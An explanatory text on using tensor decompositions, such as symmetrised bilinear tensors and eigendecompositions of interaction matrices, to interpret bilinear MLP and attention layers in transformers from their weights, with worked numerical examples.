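# Tensor decompositions of bilinear and attention layers in neural networks

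## Tensors, quadratic forms and the two kinds of transformer layer

Tensor decomposition is a family of methods for writing a large array of numbers as a combination of smaller, simpler pieces. Here, a tensor is an array with any number of indices, and the methods become worthwhile when there are three or more. They developed independently in psychometrics and quantum physics (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*), and engineers now use them mostly to shrink neural networks. A smaller group of researchers uses them for interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Some network layers only multiply and add. The weights of such a layer (the numbers that training adjusts) form a tensor that determines its output for every possible input, so researchers can study the layer without running data through it.

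### Vectors, matrices and rank

A vector is a list of numbers, such as $x = (3, 1)$, and a matrix is a rectangular table of them. The outer product of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $a_i b_j$. For $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 1)$ it is

$$ab^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of the matrix are multiples of $(3, 1)$, so its four entries are not independent. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. This matrix has rank 1, while the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other.

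The rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ maps any input $x$ to the vector $a$ scaled by the number $b \cdot x$, so the output depends on $x$ only through that number. For $x = (3, 1)$, that number is 10 and the output is $(10, 20)$.

### Quadratic forms and the spectral theorem

A quadratic form turns a vector into one number: it multiplies the entries in pairs, weights each product and adds everything up. A square matrix $M$ holds the weights:

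$$x^\top M x = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, x_i x_j .$$

With $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the form is $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, and its value at $x = (3, 1)$ is $9 + 12 + 1 = 22$. The two off-diagonal entries affect the form only through their sum, so we can always choose a symmetric matrix, meaning one that equals its mirror image across the diagonal.

Symmetry pays off through the spectral theorem. An eigenvector of $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ merely rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The theorem guarantees that every real symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has $d$ eigenvectors of length one, all perpendicular to each other, with real eigenvalues. It follows that

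$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top, \qquad x^\top M x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

In the example, the eigenvalues are 3, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-1$, along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The input $(3,1)$ has components $4/\sqrt2$ and $2/\sqrt2$ along those directions, so the quadratic form is again $3 \cdot 8 - 1 \cdot 2 = 22$. The cross term $4x_1x_2$ disappears in these coordinates. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ terms replace the table of $d^2$ pairwise interactions, and each term depends only on the input's component along one direction.

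The eigenvectors are unique up to sign if the eigenvalues all differ, but not if two are equal. For the identity matrix, for example, any perpendicular pair works.

### Why matrices are easy to simplify

Matrices that are not symmetric, or not even square, have a singular value decomposition (SVD),

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the $v_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Take the matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$. Its singular values are $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt5$, and its decomposition is

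$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand piece is the rank-1 matrix nearest to $A$, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. More generally, by the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the $k$ largest singular values and setting the others to zero gives a matrix at least as close to $A$ as any other of rank $k$ or less. Draisma, Ottaviani and Tocino (2017), in *Best rank-k approximations for tensors*, give $\sigma_k > \sigma_{k+1}$ as the condition for this matrix to be the unique nearest one.

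Two things make the problem easy. First, a nearest matrix always exists, because a sequence of matrices of rank at most $k$ cannot converge to one of higher rank. Second, the pieces of the SVD are perpendicular to one another as arrays, so dropping one does not affect the others, and the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. In the example it is 5, which is also the sum of the squared entries of the right-hand piece. The same SVD can be truncated at any $k$.

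The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the same method keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Keeping only the eigenvalue 3 in the quadratic form above gives 24 at $x = (3,1)$, while the exact value is 22.

### Third-order tensors and contraction

Ballard and Kolda (2025), in *Tensors and Their Subparts*, define the order of a tensor as its number of indices: one for a vector, two for a matrix. A third-order tensor $T$ has entries $T_{kij}$, and the easiest way to picture it is as a stack of matrices, its slices, one for each value of $k$. A $2 \times 2 \times 2$ tensor has eight entries, here in two slices:

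$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Contraction means matching an index of one array with an index of another, multiplying the corresponding entries and summing over the matched index. Ordinary matrix multiplication is a contraction. Contracting $T$ with $u = (1, 2)$ along the index $k$ gives a weighted sum of the slices,

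$$u_1 T_1 + u_2 T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Contracting both remaining indices with $x = (3,1)$ then gives $27 + 12 - 1 = 38$. So a third-order tensor is a collection of quadratic forms, and contracting it with $u$ combines them into one.

A tensor with three indices of 512 values each has 134 million entries and takes up a gigabyte at eight bytes per entry. To reduce its size, we can break it into parts, as the SVD does for a matrix. CP decomposition writes the tensor as a sum of three-way outer products with entries $a_k b_i c_j$, and Tucker decomposition writes it as a small core tensor multiplied by a matrix along each index.

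Neither has the guarantees of the matrix case. In *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors*, Brown, Kileel and Kolda (2025) prove that no real $2 \times 2 \times 2$ tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation, because for any candidate there is a closer one. SVD-style truncation does work for tensors that split into orthogonal pieces, but Draisma and colleagues point out that these are a very small subset of all tensors.

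### What a transformer computes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. An embedding table gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the architecture. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Most models also rescale the vectors before each layer, but the formulas here omit this step.

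Attention layers move information between positions. At every position $i$, three matrices turn the current vector into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one:

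$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

For example, scores of 0 and 1.1 become weights of about 0.25 and 0.75, and the weighted average of the values $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ is then about $(1,3)$. In a language model, the sums include only position $i$ and the positions before it. Each layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

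MLP layers work on one position at a time and use the same weights at every position. They typically hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Tarasov and colleagues. The older kind of MLP layer multiplies the input by a matrix $L$, replaces negative entries with zero (the ReLU function) and multiplies the result by an output matrix $D$. Shazeer (2020) tested a family of replacements in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. These compute two linear maps of the input, $Lx$ and $Rx$, and multiply them entry by entry (written $\odot$). SwiGLU first applies the swish function, $\text{swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth relative of ReLU, to one of the two. The bilinear layer omits the swish, an idea Shazeer traces through Dauphin and colleagues to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

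The table gives the three formulas and the value of one hidden unit, which is an entry of the vector that $D$ multiplies. The unit's row of $L$ is $(1, -2)$ and its row of $R$ is $(1, 1)$.

| Layer | Formula | Unit at $x = (3,1)$ | Unit at $x = (1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $D\,\max(0, Lx)$ | 1 | 0 |
| SwiGLU | $D(\text{swish}(Lx) \odot Rx)$ | 2.92 | −0.13 |
| Bilinear | $D(Lx \odot Rx)$ | 4 | −20 |

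ReLU and SwiGLU nearly switch the unit off at the second input, but the bilinear layer does not. SwiGLU and bilinear layers also have three weight matrices instead of ReLU's two, so Shazeer cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same.

### Reading activations and reading weights

A network's activations are the vectors it computes on a particular input. A feature direction is a direction in activation space along which the activations' component tracks some recognisable property of the input. For example, a model might have a negation direction, along which activations have a large component at "not" and "never" and almost none elsewhere.

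Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained on recorded activations. It learns a list of directions, usually far more than $d$, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. They then label a direction by looking at the inputs where its coefficient is largest.

Most current work interprets networks from their activations, an approach that applies to any architecture. But its results depend on which data researchers record, and it misses any behaviour that those data never trigger. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a dictionary of features describes what is present in the activations but not how the weights produced it. Researchers have tried to fill that gap with two methods that also depend on a dataset. Gradients give a linear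 approximation of the layer near a given input, and transcoders are substitute networks trained to imitate an MLP layer.

Interpreting a layer from its weights would mean drawing conclusions about all inputs at once from the matrices themselves. An entrywise nonlinearity makes this difficult. For the ReLU unit from the table, $\max(0, x_1 - 2x_2)$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 if $x_2 = 0$ and has no effect if $x_2 = 3$. The effect of one input depends on all the others because together they determine whether the unit is active. For any fixed set of active units the layer is an ordinary matrix, but the set changes from input to input. With $d$ inputs and at least $d$ hidden units in general position, there are at least $2^d$ such sets. Shazeer's models had $d = 768$, so there are more than $10^{231}$ sets, too many to examine individually.

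The bilinear unit with the same rows is $(x_1 - 2x_2)(x_1 + x_2) = x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$. Its three coefficients describe it completely and can be converted to any other basis. For example, if the features of interest are $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,-1)$, substituting $x = \alpha f + \beta g$ gives $-2\alpha^2 + 6\alpha\beta$. Feature $f$ alone lowers the unit's output, $g$ alone has no effect, and the two together add a term that raises the output when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same sign. ReLU and swish have no such expansion, and neither does the softmax in attention, because it uses exponentials and division.

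An analysis based only on weights can't show which inputs occur in practice, so it can find a large coefficient for a combination of features that no real text contains. Such analyses also tend to depend on data indirectly. For example, Pearce and colleagues need a meaningful output direction before they can start, and in deeper models they take it from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained on the model's activations on data.

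### The claim and its four premises

Pearce and colleagues conclude that interpreting models from their weights is viable even for large language models. This conclusion is right only if four conditions hold.

1. **The weights fix the function in a readable form.** The weights of any network determine its outputs, so this has to mean more than that. For a bilinear layer, one tensor should give the output for all inputs, and two layers that compute the same function should end up with the same tensor.

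2. **The tensor has simple structure.** A few pieces should reproduce most of what the layer does. Algebra gives no help here, since almost every matrix has full rank, as Brown and colleagues show with determinants. If the tensors of trained layers are simple, training made them so, and only experiments can establish it.

3. **The parts mean something.** A short list of directions can still be a list of unintelligible ones. Pearce and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees an eigenvector stands for a single concept, and they suspect that forcing eigenvectors to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret when many of them matter.

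4. **The result carries over to models in use.** Current language models have gated MLP layers, commonly with swish or a similar function called GELU, and softmax attention. They also stack many layers. Either developers must switch to layers that only multiply and add, at whatever cost in performance, or the methods must cope with the nonlinearities that are there.

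## How a bilinear layer becomes a third-order tensor

For a single bilinear layer, the first premise, that the weights fix the function in a readable form, follows from algebra. Multiplying out the layer's formula produces the tensor. Averaging this tensor with a copy whose two input indices are swapped then removes the part that never affects the output.

### Multiplying out the layer

Take the layer $y = D(Lx \odot Rx)$ with $d$ inputs and $r$ hidden units. Hidden unit $h$ computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

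$$(Lx)_h (Rx)_h = \Big(\sum_i L_{hi} x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j R_{hj} x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} L_{hi} R_{hj}\, x_i x_j .$$

Output $k$ adds up the hidden units with weights $D_{kh}$. The sums are finite, so we can reorder them and collect everything that multiplies $x_i x_j$:

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{r} D_{kh} L_{hi} R_{hj}\Big) x_i x_j = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i x_j .$$

The bracket contains only weights. It is the bilinear tensor $B$, which has one output index and two input indices. The derivation needs both factors to be plain sums over the inputs, so it fails for SwiGLU.

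Each slice $B_k$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, and output $k$ is the quadratic form $x^\top B_k x$. Often the quantity of interest is a combination of outputs, $u \cdot y$. Contracting $B$ with $u$ gives the matrix for it:

$$u \cdot y = x^\top M_u x, \qquad M_u = \sum_k u_k B_k = L^\top \operatorname{diag}(D^\top u)\, R .$$

Pearce and colleagues call this an interaction matrix, because its entries give the weight of each pair of inputs in that output. If $u$ is a token's row of the unembedding matrix and the layer is the last in the model, the layer adds $x^\top M_u x$ to that token's score (again ignoring any final rescaling).

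Here is a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = (3,1)$, $Lx = (1,7)$ and $Rx = (4,3)$, so the hidden units are $(4, 21)$ and the output is $(25, -13)$. To get the tensor, take the outer product of each row of $L$ with the same row of $R$:

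$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for unit 1}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for unit 2}.$$

The first row of $D$ adds these two matrices, and the second row takes twice the first minus the second:

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -5 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Evaluating the two quadratic forms at $(3,1)$ gives 25 and $-13$ again. For $u = (1,1)$ the interaction matrix is $B_1 + B_2$, with rows $(3,3)$ and $(-6,-6)$, and its quadratic form at $(3,1)$ equals 12. Unit 2 has no effect on this sum because its two output weights cancel.

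For realistic sizes, $B$ has many more entries than the matrices it comes from. In Shazeer's models, with $d = 768$ and $r = 2048$, one layer's three matrices have 4.7 million entries in total, while its tensor has 453 million, 96 times as many. We can compute any single interaction matrix as $L^\top \operatorname{diag}(D^\top u) R$ without building the whole tensor.

### The part of the tensor that does nothing

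The off-diagonal entries of $B_1$ are 1 and $-1$. Only their sum affects the output, so they cancel and the first output is $3x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$. The raw tensor therefore suggests an interaction between the two inputs that is absent from this output.

The general remedy is to split the matrix into two parts:

$$M = \tfrac12 (M + M^\top) + \tfrac12 (M - M^\top).$$

The first part is symmetric. The second, call it $A$, is antisymmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The number $x^\top A x$ equals its own transpose, so

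$$x^\top A x = x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x ,$$

and the only number equal to its own negative is zero. This holds for every input, so $A$ can be dropped. Doing so in every slice gives the symmetrised tensor,

$$B^{\text{sym}}_{kij} = \tfrac12 (B_{kij} + B_{kji}) = \tfrac12 \sum_h D_{kh}\,(L_{hi} R_{hj} + R_{hi} L_{hj}).$$

In the example its slices are

$$B^{\text{sym}}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{\text{sym}}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

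### When two layers compute the same function

Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) derives this from polarisation, a classical one-to-one correspondence between symmetric tensors and polynomials whose terms all have the same degree.

One direction is obvious, since equal tensors give equal outputs. For the other, suppose we know only the function $q(x) = x^\top S x$, with $S$ symmetric. Let $e_i$ be the input with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

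$$S_{ii} = q(e_i), \qquad S_{ij} = \tfrac12\big(q(e_i + e_j) - q(e_i) - q(e_j)\big).$$

The function's values determine every entry of $S$, so two different symmetric matrices can't give the same function. For the first output above, $q(1,0) = 3$, $q(0,1) = -2$ and $q(1,1) = 1$, so the off-diagonal entry is $\tfrac12(1 - 3 + 2) = 0$. A bilinear layer's outputs at $d(d+1)/2$ well-chosen inputs therefore determine its outputs everywhere.

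Now compare the example with a layer whose weights are

$$L' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D' = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three matrices look nothing like the earlier ones. The hidden units at $(3,1)$ are 13 and 88 instead of 4 and 21, and even the raw tensors differ:

$$B'_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B'_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -3 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

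But symmetrising them gives the same two slices as before, so the layers agree on every input. At $(3,1)$ both return $(25, -13)$.

Every bilinear layer allows some rewrites of this kind, known as gauge freedom. We can reorder the hidden units, swap a row of $L$ with the same row of $R$, or double a row of $L$ and halve the matching row of $R$. The example goes further, because neither new hidden unit is a rescaled copy of an old one. Comparing two layers matrix by matrix, or unit by unit, can therefore miss that they compute the same function.

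So a single bilinear layer meets the first premise, but it is "readable" only in a limited sense. Its symmetrised tensor is a standard form that doesn't depend on how training arranged the weights, but for one of Shazeer's layers it still contains 227 million independent numbers.

### Biases

Many layers also add constants, called biases, to their weighted sums. With bias vectors $b$ and $c$ the layer becomes $D\big((Lx + b) \odot (Rx + c)\big)$, and multiplying out gives

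$$\underbrace{D(Lx \odot Rx)}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{D(c \odot Lx + b \odot Rx)}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{D(b \odot c)}_{\text{constant}} .$$

The labels come from Pearce and colleagues. In a ReLU layer, a bias shifts the point at which a unit becomes active, while biases in a bilinear layer also create terms that are linear in the input.

To keep everything in one tensor, append a constant 1 to the input, $\tilde x = (1, x)$, and attach $b$ and $c$ to $L$ and $R$ as an extra first column. The layer then has the old form with $d + 1$ inputs, and all the results above carry over. Take the first hidden unit of the example and give it biases 1 and 2:

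$$(x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)(x_1 + x_2 + 2) = x_1^2 - x_1 x_2 - 2x_2^2 + 3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2 .$$

Its symmetrised matrix, with rows and columns in the order $1, x_1, x_2$, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -1.5 & -0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant is in the top left corner. Each linear coefficient is split equally between the rest of the first row and the rest of the first column, and the lower right block is the interaction matrix from before.

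Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. The exception was a toy task in which a network had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target image or to its negative. That decision needs a threshold, and without biases the network learned quadratic substitutes, which generalised poorly. They also report that training often fails to use the extra flexibility that biases provide.

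### What sums of pairwise products can express

If two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, their product $x_1 x_2$ is a logical AND. Its interaction matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal. The square $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is XOR, because it is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Pearce and colleagues describe squared terms $(v \cdot x)^2$ as XOR-like for the same reason. If $v$ has positive and negative entries, an input that overlaps with only the positive or only the negative entries gives a large value, while one that overlaps with both gives a small value because the overlaps cancel.

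The resemblance to logic is looser for general inputs. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ is also 1 when both inputs are $-1$. Multiplying the input of a bias-free layer by $a$ multiplies its output by $a^2$, so $x$ and $-x$ always give the same output. Nonzero linear functions don't scale this way, so the layer generally needs a bias to produce a linear term. The exception is when inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, where a square can replace a linear term because $x_1^2 = x_1$. A logical NOT still needs a bias there, because it has to return 1 when the input is 0.

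These limits apply to the layer alone. In a transformer, the residual stream adds the input back, so the block has a linear part. Most models also rescale each vector to a standard size before the layer, which removes the quadratic growth but not the symmetry between $x$ and $-x$.

A single layer can't compute the AND of three inputs, $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with or without biases, because it never multiplies more than two inputs together. That restriction is also what makes the layer easy to analyse. If the input is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, the output is

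$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, B(f_i, f_j), \qquad \text{where } B(x, y)_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i y_j .$$

However many features are active, we can study their interactions two at a time and add up the results.

### From gating to interpretability

The bilinear layer came out of work on improving neural network performance. Gating means multiplying one signal by another that controls how much of it passes, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces its use in neural networks back to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) simplified gating to a product of two linear maps, one of which passes through a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1. They called this a gated linear unit. Unlike the LSTM's version, it left one factor linear, which kept the training signal from fading as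 it passed back through many layers.

Dauphin and colleagues used the bilinear layer as a control to measure how much the sigmoid contributed. They compared perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would match a model's uncertainty, on a benchmark of almost a billion words. A stack of purely linear layers had a perplexity of 115. Bilinear layers lowered it to 61, and restoring the sigmoid lowered it by about another 20, so multiplication alone accounted for most of the improvement over a linear network.

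In Shazeer's transformers, the bilinear version beat ReLU and came close to SwiGLU, which later became standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Shazeer did not explain why gating helps, and according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, the theoretical reasons remain poorly understood.

Sharkey (2023) proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. The note, which contains no experiments, derives the tensor for the hidden units, without the output matrix $D$. Networks may represent far more features than they have neurons, perhaps exponentially many, which would be too many to list. The note argues that the tensor form could help with this problem. Sharkey hopes to understand instead how a layer builds its features from a smaller set, much as we understand a program from its code without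 looking at every possible run.

Sharkey explains why bilinear layers suit this plan by writing a layer's hidden units as $m(x) \odot Wx$, where the "modifier" $m(x)$ rescales the entries of a linear map. In a ReLU layer, $m(x)$ consists of zeros and ones, and you have to run the layer on an input to find them. In a bilinear layer, $m(x)$ is $Lx$ and $W$ is $R$, so each input feature's contribution to the modifier is known in advance. Sharkey labels this part of the note speculative.

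### The path expansion of a one-layer transformer

The note also extends path expansion, a technique that Elhage and colleagues had developed for transformers without MLP layers. It multiplies out a model's formula into a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the output scores. In models with MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues could follow these routes only as far as the inputs of the hidden units, because the GELU function can't be multiplied out this way. With a bilinear layer, the expansion can continue through the hidden units.

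Consider one position in the text. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token and $g_a$ the vector that attention head $a$ adds at this position:

$$g_a = \sum_q \alpha^a_q\, W_a e_q .$$

Here $q$ runs over the current and earlier positions, $e_q$ is the embedding of the token at position $q$, $\alpha^a_q$ is the head's attention weight for it, and $W_a$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The MLP layer receives $z = e + \sum_a g_a$ and adds $B(z, z)$. Applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the total gives the scores for the next token:

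$$W_U e + \sum_a W_U g_a + W_U B(e,e) + \sum_a W_U B(g_a, e) + \sum_a W_U B(e, g_a) + \sum_{a, a'} W_U B(g_a, g_{a'}) .$$

(Sharkey's printed equation omits $W_U$ from the four MLP terms, evidently by mistake.)

| Term | Route | What it adds to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| $W_U e$ | Straight from embedding to unembedding | A fixed table of which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack" |
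| $W_U g_a$ | Through one head | A separate contribution from each attended token |
| $W_U B(e,e)$ | Through the MLP layer only | A nonlinear correction that depends on the current token alone |
| $W_U B(g_a, e)$ | Head output into $L$, current token into $R$ | Joint effects of an attended token and the current one |
| $W_U B(e, g_a)$ | Current token into $L$, head output into $R$ | The same kind of joint effect with the roles swapped |
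| $W_U B(g_a, g_{a'})$ | Head outputs into both $L$ and $R$ | Joint effects of two attended tokens, found by the same head or by different ones |

Only the sum of the two mixed terms is meaningful, although Sharkey treats them as separate. For the first output of the example layer, suppose $e = (3,1)$ and a single head adds $g = (1,1)$. The MLP output at $z = (4,2)$ is 40, of which $B(e,e)$ contributes 25, $B(g,g)$ contributes 1, and the mixed terms contribute the remaining 14. The mixed terms are 5 and 9 with the first set of weights, but 3 and 11 with the second set, even though both sets compute the same function. With the symmetrised tensor, both terms are 7, so we can merge them into one.

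The number of terms grows quadratically with the number of heads $H$. There are $(H+1)^2$ routes through the MLP layer, or $(H+1)(H+2)/2$ after merging, which is 91 for a layer with 12 heads. Sharkey leaves the expansions for two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

The expansion is a polynomial only when the attention weights are held fixed. These weights come from a softmax and change with the input, so the matrices alone don't determine the size of each term. Rescaling before the MLP layer multiplies all the MLP terms by the same input-dependent factor, which changes their sizes relative to the first two terms but not relative to one another.

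Sharkey suggests studying the tensor itself by looking at its largest entries or by applying a higher-order SVD, which first flattens the tensor into matrices. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) instead contracts the tensor with a meaningful output direction $u$. The result is a single symmetric matrix, so the spectral theorem applies.

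## Eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for one output

For a layer with 512 inputs, the interaction matrix $M_u$ of a single output direction $u$ holds about 131,000 pairwise interactions. Diagonalising $M_u$ replaces them with at most 512 terms, ranked by size. Pearce and colleagues base most of their analysis on this step.

### From an output direction to a ranked list

The method has three steps:

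1. Choose an output direction $u$ with a known meaning. In an image classifier, this can be the row of the final matrix that computes the score for one class.
2. Compute $M_u = L^\top \operatorname{diag}(D^\top u)\, R$ and symmetrise it.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, and sort them by the absolute value of $\lambda_i$.

By the spectral theorem, the output is then

$$u \cdot y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

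Pearce and colleagues call each term the activation of its eigenvector. Squares are never negative, so a term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output and a term with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The $d$ terms sum exactly to the layer's output.

For the two-input layer from the previous section with $u = (1,1)$, the symmetrised matrix has rows $(3, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -6)$. Its eigenvalues are 3.24, along $(0.99, -0.16)$, and $-6.24$, along $(0.16, 0.99)$. At $x = (3,1)$ the two terms are 25.4 and $-13.4$, which add up to 12 as before.

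To shorten the list, we keep the $k$ terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank $k$ or less is closer to $M_u$ than the resulting matrix. For unit-norm inputs, the output error is at most $|\lambda_{k+1}|$, and no other combination of $k$ squares has a smaller worst-case error.

This guarantee weights all input directions equally, but real data are not spread evenly across them. In the example, keeping only the term with eigenvalue $-6.24$ gives $-13.4$ at $(3,1)$ instead of the correct output, 12, because the input lies mostly along the other eigenvector. So we have to measure how well a truncated layer performs on actual inputs.

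The guarantee also applies to only one output at a time. For $u = (1,0)$, the same layer's interaction matrix has eigenvalues 3 and $-2$, with eigenvectors along the two axes, so each output has its own eigenvectors. Tucker decomposition, covered later, computes directions that all outputs share.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because $(v \cdot x)^2$ and $(-v \cdot x)^2$ are equal. If we draw $v$ as an image, with positive entries in blue and negative ones in red, we could swap the colours, since only the contrast between regions matters. The sign of the eigenvalue is not arbitrary, because the layer's weights determine it.

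### A product becomes two squares

Suppose a layer computes $y = x_1 x_2$. The eigenvalues of its symmetrised matrix are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The layer multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, but the eigenvectors correspond to their sum, which raises the output, and their difference, which lowers it. A reader would have to combine the two to recognise the product.

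Truncation works badly here too. The two eigenvalues have equal magnitude, so there is no reason to prefer either. Keeping only the positive one gives $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is correct at $(1,1)$ but gives $\tfrac14$ instead of $0$ at $(1,0)$ and $0$ instead of $-1$ at $(1,-1)$.

The same thing happens with any single hidden unit. Let $l$ and $r$ be its rows of $L$ and $R$, so that it computes $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$ and its symmetrised matrix is $S = \tfrac12(l r^\top + r l^\top)$. Write $a = l/|l|$ and $b = r/|r|$ for the same rows scaled to length one, and $c = a \cdot b$ for the cosine of the angle between them. Then

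$$S(a + b) = \tfrac12 |l||r|\,(c + 1)(a + b), \qquad S(a - b) = \tfrac12 |l||r|\,(c - 1)(a - b).$$

So $a+b$ and $a-b$ are eigenvectors. Since $|l||r|c = l \cdot r$, their eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_\pm = \frac{l \cdot r \pm |l||r|}{2}.$$

All directions perpendicular to both rows have eigenvalue zero. Unless the rows are parallel, $l \cdot r$ is smaller in absolute value than $|l||r|$, so $\lambda_+$ is positive and $\lambda_-$ is negative regardless of what the hidden unit has learned. In the example with $u = (1,1)$, only the unit with rows $(1,-2)$ and $(1,1)$ contributes, with weight 3, so the nonzero eigenvalues are $3(-1 \pm \sqrt{10})/2$, or about 3.24 and $-6.24$.

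If a matrix has just one positive and one negative eigenvalue, we can recover the product by factoring the difference of squares:

$$\lambda_+ (v_+ \cdot x)^2 - |\lambda_-| (v_- \cdot x)^2 = \big(p + q\big)\big(p - q\big), \qquad p = \sqrt{\lambda_+}\; v_+ \cdot x, \quad q = \sqrt{|\lambda_-|}\; v_- \cdot x .$$

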